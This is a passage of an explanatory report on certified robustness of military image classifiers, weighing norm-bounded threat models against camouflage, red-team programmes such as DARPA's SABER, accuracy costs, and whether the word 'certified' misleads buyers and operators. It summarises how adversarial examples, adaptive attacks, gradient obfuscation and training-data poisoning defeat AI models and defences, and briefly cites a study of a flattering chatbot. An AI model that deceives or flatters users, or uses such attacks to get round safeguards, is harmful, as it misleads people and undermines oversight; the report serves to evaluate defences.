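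Attackers may also have easier options. Researchers often justify their defences by citing the danger of altered stop signs, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle.

They also tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to larger ones. They used a model that reads handwritten digits and that nobody had broken with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the model failed on every picture. Drawing a single line across the picture also fooled it, after a median of six tries. A defence can therefore work within its stated limit and be useless beyond it. But this was one model on a simple image set, and its robustness came from training rather than a proof, so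 certified models might not all fail in the same way.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He wrote that errors on a random test set may matter less for security than whether attackers can find errors easily and repeat them. In his view, the right balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on the conditions of use, including how often attackers are present. In the paper's example, a model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers use the specified method at least 7.1% of the time.

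The same calculation works for the drone. Suppose an ordinary model labels 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 5% of pictures that an attacker has altered within the certified limit. The drone's model manages 90% and at least 61%. If p is the share of pictures altered within the limit and the rest are unaltered, the drone's model is certain to do better when

0.90(1 − p) + 0.61p > 0.95(1 − p) + 0.05p,

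which means when p is above about 8.2%. If the enemy nearly always makes larger changes instead, p may never get that high. Unless the drone's model also resists those larger changes better, the army has then given up accuracy for very little.

Critics who call the threat model too strong argue that it assumes attackers have too much access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. Gradients show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, and researchers use them to design attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples.

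A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working detector of phishing websites, which impersonate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found techniques that had been known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few tries as possible. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 tries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

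This evidence is incomplete because the 9,000 pages were cases where the detector was uncertain, which excludes any page it confidently passed as safe. Phishers also profit from cheap, repeatable methods, whereas a state can spend far more on a single target and, if it captures a drone, can study the model at leisure. Apruzzese and colleagues end by saying of their title claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

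Later work on civilian systems adds support for the criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. This doubt about motive matters less in war, when an enemy has an obvious reason to attack.

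In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with how people use AI in practice. They note that researchers often study a model alone, although deployed models are part of a larger pipeline. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems impractical, because outsiders cannot access the model's gradients or easily query it.

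Researchers still use the norm-bounded attacker. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a paper on models that turn pictures and instructions into a robot's actions, calls this attacker the field's standard and a conservative baseline. The paper leaves corrupted training data, backdoors and changes in the input distribution to a separate safety analysis.

If the threat model gives an attacker more access than a real adversary would have, a certificate based on it is still valid but may not be worth the trade-offs. For example, an army whose enemies can't reach the image feed may have accepted lower accuracy on ordinary images, or the long computing times of randomized smoothing, to prevent an attack that nobody could carry out.

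### Evidence from the field

Armies used camouflage and decoys long before machines interpreted images, and these methods require no access to a data feed. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, recounts how marines evaded a detection system with simple disguises. Such disguises change the image far more than any small-norm limit allows. But one anecdote about one system cannot show how often disguises work.

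The decoy aircraft and the coverings over real aircraft used in the war in Ukraine are harder to interpret. They may be meant to fool a person studying satellite pictures, a missile's guidance system or a drone's classifier. Their presence on an airfield doesn't show that any model gave a wrong label.

Bastian's briefing illustrates possible physical attacks on an infrared target-recognition system, with a decoy and camouflage alongside the real target. The illustration is a planning example, not a record of an actual attack.

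DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers fully controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings.

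Critics of certificates can cite no documented battlefield case in which an enemy defeated a certified model by exceeding its limits, and defenders can cite none in which an enemy stayed within them. The critics still seem to have the stronger argument, since disguising vehicles is ordinary military practice, while secretly altering an image feed takes unusual access. But their argument relies on the effort each attack takes and on the habits of civilian criminals, and an intelligence service that already had access to a feed might behave quite differently.

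SABER should provide better evidence, because its red team can combine physical, cyber and electronic methods. The team will try to slow an autonomous ground vehicle in the first set of exercises and to make a drone's mission fail in the second. Each set lasts nine months and includes four experiments. DARPA will vary how much the red team knows about the system, and the team must consider several sensors at once, such as the vehicle's cameras and laser scanner.

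Bastian's briefing proposes to score the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the weights θ add up to one. A red team scores higher if it slows the vehicle more, works faster or spends less.

Suppose two attacks both halve the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and the three weights are equal. A subtle change to the image feed with T = 0.8 and C = 0.6 scores about 1.6, while a covering placed in the vehicle's path with T = 0.2 and C = 0.1 scores about 3.8. These values are invented, but they show how the score is higher for the easier attack, which Apruzzese and colleagues expect real attackers to choose. If the red team rarely used small changes, this might mean only that other methods were easier.

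No results from the exercises appear to be public as of early October 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks for SABER and take part in field tests, so its work could continue into 2028. The programme is classified at the Secret level and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the full results.

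Military units may soon receive similar vehicles. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*, DARPA confirmed in January 2026 that RACER, its software for driving off-road without GPS or pre-mapped routes, had completed its final operational tests and was ready for transfer to the forces. One prospective contractor assumed in a question to DARPA that SABER's red team would attack a RACER vehicle, but DARPA's answer did not confirm this.

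## What is the argument that a narrow guarantee still adds value?

Mangal and colleagues admit that few developers have adopted certified defences, and that many deploy models despite the danger of adversarial examples. They still defend certification as proof that a model meets a minimum requirement, even if enemies go beyond the certified radius. They add that training for robustness can improve a model in other ways, and that a more reliable model can make it easier to prove a whole system safe.

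### Proofs and the record of broken defences

Attackers often find adversarial examples by following a model's gradients. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so standard attacks fail and the model looks safe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper also describes attacks that overcome it.

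Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat one particular defence, but this did not solve the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past all twelve of the language model defences they attacked, most of them with a success rate above 90%. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

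These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because each team chose which ones to attack. The 2025 results also concern language models, where certificates for small pixel changes don't apply. They show how badly tests can mislead a developer, but not that a proof would have helped.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the same history and concludes that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples, still holds up against attacks. But its protection does not carry over to other threat models, and it scales poorly to large models.

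The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a "Shadow Attack" that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. Such an attack has to exceed the certified radius or exploit a fault in the proof or the software.

A more serious difficulty is that certified radii are often too small to cover even changes that people cannot see, as both *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* and Cullen and colleagues point out. A proof may therefore miss many of the subtle attacks that first led researchers to look for proofs.

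The guarantee gives the program office a result that stays valid as long as the model doesn't change. A military system may stay in service for many years, and each new attack method can call the old tests into question. A better attack within the radius could lower the drone's tested 78% but not its guaranteed 61%.

### Robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues also see robustness to small input changes as a sign that a model is using the right information. In their example, a model that had learned to associate tennis balls with dogs, because the two often appeared together in its training data, would label a cat as a dog if there was a tennis ball in the picture. A drone's model might similarly learn to recognise tanks by the churned ground around them.

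On this view, an adversarial example reveals the same kind of fault. The change to the picture means nothing to a person but alters the model's answer, so the model must be relying on something irrelevant. Mangal and colleagues doubt that more training data will fix this, because adversarial examples are unlike the pictures developers normally collect. They also note that the largest models of the time still had the problem.

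Nobody can write a formula for the ideal requirement, which would cover every change that leaves a picture's meaning intact. A second network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both at once. Mangal and colleagues therefore settle for a norm limit, which a certifier can check.

Cullen and colleagues partly agree that failing the check matters, since they regard a missing certificate as the only reliable signal a user gets. But a certificate can also be missing because the certifier is too weak. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared ways of training the same small network. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, one adversarially trained network withstood strong attacks on 98.95% of the test images. The certifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and could not prove robustness for any of them. A program office that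 insisted on certificates would reject this network.

A successful attack within the radius is better evidence of a fault than a missing proof, and testers can look for such an attack without a certifier. Testers can therefore reject many bad models this way. The certificate matters for the models that pass, because it shows that they didn't pass only because the attacks were weak.

Missing certificates are more useful when developers have trained the network for certification. Mao and colleagues compared six such training methods on 10,000 MNIST pictures at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. All six failed to certify the same 452 pictures, when almost none would be expected if the methods had failed independently. The same pattern appeared with other certifiers, network designs and image sets, which suggests that some pictures are inherently hard. An evaluator could check whether the drone's uncertified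 pictures have something in common, such as low sun or half-hidden vehicles, and ask the red team to concentrate on those conditions.

Even so, meeting a minimum requirement proves little about fitness for war, just as passing an eye test doesn't show that someone can drive.

### Benefits beyond the certified radius

Certificates would be worth more if the training that makes them possible also protected models against larger changes. Researchers have tested this with natural corruptions such as fog and blur, and with physical attacks such as stickers, with mixed results.

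Mao and colleagues tested certified networks on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption not seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training helped with most of them but failed on changes in brightness. Its effects, good or bad, were often large. A network's rank in certified accuracy would also be a poor guide for a buyer trying to predict its rank on corrupted pictures.

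The training method also matters for randomized smoothing. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) presents a method that adjusts training to each picture. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, it was more accurate than the competing methods for 11 of 15 types of corruption. SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains the smoothed model on adversarial examples, did no better overall than training on noisy pictures.

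In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the average certified radius of smoothed models, counting it as zero whenever the model's label was wrong. For three well-known training methods, this average fell by up to 56% on corruptions such as blur, fog and frost. They also report performance drops of 35% to 75% on weather-type corruptions.

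The models did much better on speckled noise. Developers train smoothed models on random noise that varies from pixel to pixel, while fog changes large areas together. Models with robust training but no certificates kept high accuracy on the foggy pictures, so the pictures weren't simply too difficult. Sun and colleagues improved the certificates by training on a wider range of altered pictures, with average gains of 18.3% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on CIFAR-100 benchmarks. The weakness therefore lay at least partly in the training and not in the method of proof.

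Physical attacks are a harder test. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, added computer-generated spectacle frames to pictures of ten people's faces. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture, and the attacker chose their pattern. With randomized smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak attacks, and strong attacks often drove it almost to zero. Adversarial training did better, but accuracy was still under 40% against strong attacks.

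Smoothing worked better against stickers on stop signs. Its best version labelled slightly more than 60% of the signs correctly under strong attack, while the best adversarially trained model stayed under 50%. The test set had only 40 signs, so each sign counted for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Smoothing's accuracy was still nearly 40 points lower than on clean signs.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the defences were simply weak and found that the models were much more robust to the small changes they had been trained to resist. The main problem was therefore a mismatch between the training and the attack. Training on images with an adversarial rectangle pasted over part of the scene gave much better protection against both spectacles and stickers. An army that expects an enemy to use patches has good reason to start with this kind of training.

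Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tong and colleagues in which norm-based training did protect a malware detector against realistic evasion, so transfer can work in other fields. But none of these experiments used military images, and success with malware doesn't show that a drone can recognise a tank in fog or under a net. An assurance case would need tests in those conditions to support that claim.

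### From a model to a whole system

An army needs a vehicle or drone to behave safely, and a stable label is only part of that. Mangal and colleagues call the link between a model's robustness and the safety of the larger system "relatively unexplored". They report that Calinescu and colleagues (2022) and Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023), who studied machines that act on camera images, observed that a more accurate vision model can lead to a stronger proof of safety for the whole system. Calinescu and colleagues also observed that robustly trained models tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are locally robust.

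A simplified example shows how a guarantee about a model can enter a proof about a vehicle. Suppose an unmanned truck is always in the middle of the road, at its edge or off it. At each step, a vision model tells the truck which way to steer. A correct reading keeps the truck in the middle or brings it back there. A wrong reading moves it one place outwards, so two wrong readings in a row take it from the middle off the road. If each reading is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the average number of steps before a truck that starts in the middle leaves the road is

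1/e² + 1/e.

With ordinary errors of 5%, the truck lasts 420 steps on average. An attacker might then alter the pictures within a limit at which the model has a certified accuracy of 80%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so at most 20% of readings are wrong and the truck lasts at least 30 steps on average. Without any guarantee, the worst case is that every reading is wrong and the truck leaves the road after two steps.

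The system can also run the certifier during use and ignore readings that fail. Suppose no one is attacking, and 100 typical readings divide as follows.

| | Passes the check | Fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 80 | 15 |
| Wrong reading | 1 | 4 |

If the truck keeps its current position on the road whenever a reading fails, it lasts 8,200 steps on average instead of 420. This gain depends on the pattern Calinescu and colleagues observed, in which 1 in 81 readings that pass is wrong, compared with 4 in 19 of those that fail.

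All these figures assume that errors are independent, that the measured error rates hold on the road in question and that the truck moves exactly as described. Mud on the lens or a patch beside the road could spoil several readings in a row, and two are enough. The figure of 30 steps also assumes that the attacker stays within the limit, so the proof about the truck holds only under the same restriction as the certificate it uses.

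Mangal and colleagues infer from the two works that more robust vision models can directly improve a system's safety, but this doesn't quite follow. A model may be more accurate on its robust inputs than on its other inputs, but making it more robust won't necessarily make it more accurate overall. If robust training raised the truck's ordinary error rate from 5% to 10%, its average time on the road without an attacker would fall from 420 steps to 110.

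Bensalem and colleagues consider it an open question whether and how guarantees about a component can extend to the whole system. They also warn that studying the AI component alone may miss dangers that come from its interactions with other parts. They would analyse and test the complete system first, then examine the component in detail. A certificate could supply a number for such an analysis, but engineers would still have to model the rest of the system and check that model against the real machine.

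### The price of the guarantee

Mao and colleagues' comparison measures fairly directly how much certification reduces accuracy, because every training method used the same type of network. The table gives limits as ℓ∞ changes. The certified training figures in each row come from the method with the highest certified accuracy.

| Image set and limit | Ordinary training: accuracy without attack | Adversarial training: accuracy without attack | Adversarial training: accuracy under strong attack | Certified training: accuracy without attack | Certified training: certified accuracy |
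|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 79.0% | 42.5% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Certified training barely lowers ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits but lowers it substantially on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, accuracy falls by 37 percentage points, which raises the number of wrong labels per 1,000 clean pictures from 87 to 457.

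Adversarial training is a harder comparison because it also offers robustness and has held up well against attacks so far. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, the adversarially trained network is about ten points more accurate than the certified one on clean pictures. It is also more accurate under attack, at 72.4% compared with 67.7%. A buyer who chooses the certified network gives up both advantages for a guarantee that no attack within the limit, including future ones, can reduce its accuracy on those test pictures below 64.4%.

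Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the enemy attacks and how much attacks improve. If the enemy alters half of all pictures within the limit, the certified network is guaranteed to be more accurate overall only if a new attack lowers the other network's accuracy on altered pictures from 72.4% to below about 54%. If the enemy alters every picture, the threshold is about 64%. If the enemy alters only one picture in ten, the certified network cannot catch up, because it loses too much accuracy on clean pictures. Many broken defences have lost far more accuracy than this, but adversarial training has not been among them.

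Mangal and colleagues believe that the loss of accuracy will shrink. They argue that developers do not, in principle, have to choose between accuracy and robustness. If pictures with different labels are far enough apart, some function labels all of them correctly, keeps those labels the same under every change within the limit, and is easy to certify from its Lipschitz constant. Well-known arguments for an unavoidable trade-off are based on data in which nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels, and robustness makes little sense for such data anyway.

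But the existence of such a function doesn't mean anyone can train a network to match it. Mangal and colleagues accept that this may be difficult, and that a certifiable network probably needs more capacity than one that is merely robust. Their argument is a reason to fund research, but a program office choosing among today's models still has to accept the losses in the table.

Certification also uses time and money that could go into tests of other attacks. If the certifier took 1,000 seconds for each of the drone's 1,000 test pictures, one machine would need more than eleven days to finish. The same resources might support a trial with netting, decoys and painted vehicles, which are much closer to ordinary military practice. Lipschitz networks avoid most of this computation but still lose accuracy.

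Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but they fear that a certificate could lead people to neglect other defences or stop improving the model. They do not measure how often this happens. Testing a model before trying to certify it would reduce the risk. Bensalem and colleagues describe a development process from FOCETA, a European research project, in which engineers first search for failures and check whether the model's explanations make sense to people. The engineers attempt a formal proof only when these checks find no problems. For the drone, cheap trials with real camouflage would come first, and a model that failed them would not go on to certification.

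### What DARPA wants from mathematical guarantees

DARPA is funding research into mathematical guarantees for AI, but mostly for properties other than resistance to small pixel changes. DARPA's *AIQ* page describes a programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified, that concentrates on generative AI. Its researchers will test the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement, can guarantee which abilities a system has and when they will or will not appear.

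The AIQ programme also seeks guarantees about generalisation, meaning performance on inputs that the developers didn't test. These guarantees would cover a much larger range of inputs than a robustness certificate does. Current evaluations resemble school quizzes, and DARPA sees no reason to expect a model to give the same answer when somebody rewords a question.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 research agenda, sets out problems for university teams. It notes that attacks on AI now go beyond subtle changes in data to include manipulating software agents and attacking live systems repeatedly and adaptively. It asks for several kinds of provable protection but does not mention certificates for norm-bounded changes. It also calls for benchmarks that use realistic threat models and produce results officials could trust when deciding whether to authorise a system.

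One request is for provably secure sandboxes, which restrict what an AI agent may do and what information it may pass on. The defender sets these restrictions and the surrounding software enforces them, so the guarantee could hold even if the agent misbehaves. A certified radius gives the defender no such control, because the enemy decides how much to change the input.

Another request is for ways to limit how much compromised training data can influence a model. This is closer to a robustness certificate. A proof might show, for example, that no set of ten malicious files in the training set could change a particular label. The guarantee would not cover an enemy who inserted eleven.

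## Does the word "certified" mislead program offices and operators?

A valid certificate can still give the people who rely on it a false belief about the system. Cullen and colleagues think this is likely, but there is little direct evidence. Labels on AI products raise trust in some experiments but not in others, and none of the experiments described below tested a robustness certificate on people who buy or operate military systems.

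### How a true certificate can produce a false belief

In defence, "certified" usually means that an authority has granted an approval it can withdraw. A robustness certificate is the output of software and has no issuing authority. The supplier may have run that software on its own model, using images it chose. A program manager who hears that "the model is certified" may assume that an independent body examined it and found it fit for use.

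Who people think issued a certificate could matter a great deal. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, tested trust seals for AI systems in a preregistered online study. The seals generally did not affect participants' trust, but trust rose when participants trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, although seals for it were the ones they understood least. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, wanted a central issuer so that companies could not each make up their own label. Companies can do something close to that with robustness certificates by choosing the norm, the radius and the test images.

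People can also drop the conditions of a result when they summarise it. The drone's certified accuracy might change like this as it passes from the engineers to the operator.

| Where it appears | Possible wording | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | On 61% of 1,000 daylight test pictures, the label is correct and no change up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm can alter it | – |
| Supplier's summary | 61% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | The norm and the daylight conditions |
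| Program office's slide | 61% certified robust against adversarial attack | The radius, so the figure seems to cover any attack |
| Operator's display | "Certified" beside the label "truck" | The percentage, and the fact that the certificate concerns attacks |

Each version shortens the one before it, and no one has to intend to deceive. Even a reader who sees the radius may not be able to use it. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius of 2 means little by itself, because all or none of the other inputs in a data set might lie within that distance.

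A program office might also cut other tests because robustness seems settled. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development, proposes checklists to help testers decide how much to test. According to one item, testers should test up to the limits of the system's hardware if the developer has defined them, and otherwise until the hardware fails.

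That rule is sensible for hardware, and the briefing does not discuss robustness certificates. But if a program office applied it to the drone and treated the certified radius as a defined limit, testers would attack the model only with changes up to 0.5, where the proof already gives a guarantee for 610 of the pictures. They would learn nothing about netting, paint or decoys. Another item on the same checklist is for developers to specify what the system should do outside the model's safe operating limits, which could prompt someone to ask about larger changes.

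An operator could make a different mistake and read "certified" as "correct". A wrong label can also have a valid certificate, but the operator's experience in ordinary use may support the misreading. If the certifier approves the 610 correct labels and 40 of the 100 wrong ones, about 94% of the certified labels are correct.

| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "certified" | 610 | 40 | 94% |
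| Not marked | 290 | 60 | 83% |

An operator who trains with this system would rightly learn that marked labels are more reliable, but the 94% holds only for pictures like those in training. If an enemy disguises a tank so heavily that the model labels it "truck" with a wide margin, the mark can still appear. The operator's experience would then be a reason to believe the wrong label.

### Security theatre and partial protection

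Security theatre means measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. Cullen and colleagues partly blame the vocabulary. Names such as "certified defence" and "certified guarantee" imply an absolute improvement in security, and the impression grows stronger when the methods are described as giving results that hold whatever the attacker does. To a reader who knows only that adversarial examples are dangerous, this sounds like a complete solution.

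Because of this impression, they think a certificate may displace other defences, so they are not reassured by the reply that even partial protection is worth having. They also disagree that clear communication with non-specialists can wait because certificates are for specialists at this stage. They argue that specialists need to understand the limits too, and that non-technical decision-makers will overestimate a certificate if nobody explains its scope.

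To see what the two sides disagree about, suppose an enemy makes 100 attempts to hide a tank from the drone, 10 by altering the image feed within the certified limit and 90 by camouflage.

- On the ten altered pictures, certified training raises accuracy from 5% to at least 61%, so the drone correctly labels about 5.6 more tanks.
- Trials with real camouflage would let engineers improve accuracy on the other 90 from 40% to 60%, which is 18 more tanks.

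If the program office pays for both the certificate and the trials, it gains 23.6. If it cancels the trials because of the certificate, it gains 5.6 and gives up 18. The certificate therefore does more harm than good if the chance of it leading to cancellation is above 5.6/18, or about 31%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out how much certified training reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. The threshold would be higher with a cheaper set of trials or an enemy that prefers to alter image feeds.

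Mangal and colleagues' defence of certification holds if that chance is low, but a high chance would support the charge of security theatre. Cullen and colleagues call the bad outcome highly likely but report no experiment, survey or case in which a certificate displaced another defence. They acknowledge that academics have little access to how organisations manage security risks, and that results from one organisation might not apply to another. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

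Publishing certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that uses them to produce minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median change more than 10% smaller.

### Do labels make people trust AI more?

Experiments on certification labels come closest to measuring the effect of the word "certified". In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss residents, matched to the population by age and sex. Each survey respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation. Respondents rated their trust in each system, then learned about a "Digital Trust Label". When they rated the same systems again as if the systems had received the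 label, trust rose for both the high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which separate groups saw an AI system with or without a "trustworthy AI" label. The system judged job applications in the first two experiments, and the third added university admissions and recommendations for music and television series. They measured cognitive trust, which is belief in a system's competence, and affective trust, which includes belief in its goodwill. Both rose in every experiment.

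In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a mathematical guarantee raises trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to an adviser. Some read about an AI adviser with no quality assurance, some about one certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, and some about one with a formal mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser. Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly raised trust.

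| Experiment | Comparison | Change in stated trust | Change in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, 302 people | Same people before and after seeing a label | High stakes: +9.1 on a 100-point scale; low stakes: +6.6 | High stakes: +8.4; low stakes: +4.6 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first experiment, 128 people | Label or no label | Cognitive +0.95, affective +0.84 on a 7-point scale | +1.10 |
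| Second experiment, 232 people | Simple label or no label | Cognitive +2.06, affective +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Third experiment, 846 people | Detailed label or a statement that the system had none; low stakes | Cognitive +0.77, affective +0.99 | +0.55 |
| Tausch and colleagues, 392 people with an AI adviser | Formal proof or no assurance | −0.12 on a 5-point scale, not significant | About €4,300 more invested, not significant |

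Scharowski and colleagues report small to medium standardised effects (0.27 to 0.51), which their design may exaggerate. Everyone answered the same questions before and after an explanation of the label, so respondents could easily guess what the researchers expected, and no group answered twice without seeing a label. De Almeida and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups. But in their third experiment, the unlabelled systems came with a statement that they had not received a certification label, which may have lowered trust in them.

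In that experiment, people who had seen a labelled system also had less trust in an unlabelled one. A program office comparing suppliers might therefore underrate a robust network that a certifier cannot verify, like the adversarially trained one in Mao and colleagues' comparison, if a competitor's network is certified.

The results of Tausch and colleagues rule out a large effect on trust for that wording and audience. Based on their group averages and spreads, the 95% range for the difference between "formally proven" and "no assurance" is about −0.34 to +0.10 points on the five-point scale. The investment results are much less informative. The same calculation, using the spread across all participants, gives a range from about €3,300 less to €11,900 more invested with the proof. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without it, but this difference could also be chance.

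One clear effect of the proof was that people who read about it were more convinced that they understood how the adviser worked and what its limits were, with an average of 3.30 out of 5 compared with 2.95. Tausch and colleagues had told them little about formal verification, and measured how well people thought they understood the system, not whether they were right. A program manager who felt the same might not think to ask for the norm and the radius.

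None of this shows false confidence directly, because the systems were imaginary and had no actual reliability to compare with people's trust. The label that Scharowski and colleagues used does offer a hint of it. Its 35 criteria cover data security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users. Interviewees noticed that it gave no measure of how often the AI was right, and some feared that a label without one could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, the same label raised trust in systems for diagnosing illness and judging loan applications, where accuracy matters greatly. Only 55% of respondents, though, agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

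Differential privacy is a useful comparison because it is also a mathematical guarantee that ordinary users cannot check. It limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, but the protection may be very weak if a parameter called ε is large. Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people in 2021 and found that companies' descriptions gave people haphazard and sometimes misleading expectations of what the method protects. In 2022, Mary Anne Smart, Dhruv Sood and Kristen Vaccaro tested whether explanations that hid important parameters would persuade people to share more of their browsing history. The explanations made little difference, because most people had decided whether to share before they heard about the protection.

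Taken together, these studies suggest that people often misunderstand a formal guarantee but do not always act on the misunderstanding.

### Does trust change what people do?

An operator's stated trust matters less than whether they check a system's label before acting on it. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of a research paper with the same title, describes an experiment that measured trust and vigilance in 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before using it, participants who were told it was certified trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). After use, the system's reliability mattered most, and the certificate's direct effects on trust and vigilance had disappeared. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their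 trust.

According to the summary, certification also helped people follow correct advice more often when the system was unreliable. This does not show whether certification creates false confidence, which depends on how often people also follow wrong advice. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the original paper, but they point to a plausible danger that a certificate may influence users most at the start, before they have seen the system fail.

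Tausch and colleagues also found that the investment's results affected trust more than assurance did. They later told participants that the investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, partly because of market conditions. Trust then differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect.

Daily use may correct false confidence in a system if people use it in the conditions for which they need it. But a military operator could use the drone for years without meeting an enemy who tries to deceive it. Good results in those years would show that the model handles ordinary pictures, but they would be almost no evidence that it can withstand attacks.

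Other experiments show that wording can change attitudes without changing decisions. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people received guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flatters its users. Among 2,610 people, the two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

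If a warning can lower stated trust without much reducing the influence of the advice, a trust questionnaire may not predict well what an operator will do with a marked label. Operators can also trust a system too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people who saw an AI system's weaknesses early underestimated it and relied on it less. An operator who ignores correct labels can also put troops in danger.

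None of these studies reports using acquisition staff or military operators. The participants were mostly members of the public, students and paid online volunteers, who judged loans, job applications, investments or household products. They had not been trained on the system, did not answer to a commander and had no contract to enforce. Tausch and colleagues suggest studying professional buyers, whose expertise might lead to different results. Expertise could help buyers notice that a certified radius is tiny, but it could also make them more impressed by a mathematical proof.

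In a fairly simple experiment on program offices, researchers could give acquisition staff the same evidence about the drone, describe the robustness result as "certified" to only half of them, and ask how much they would spend on camouflage trials. The difference between the groups would help estimate how often a certificate displaces other tests. The argument about security theatre lacks this estimate. For operators, researchers should measure trust in the output separately from trust in the "certified" mark beside it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) did something similar for confidence scores, with separate questions about the AI's predictions, its scores and its overall capability.

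### The Nimrod safety case

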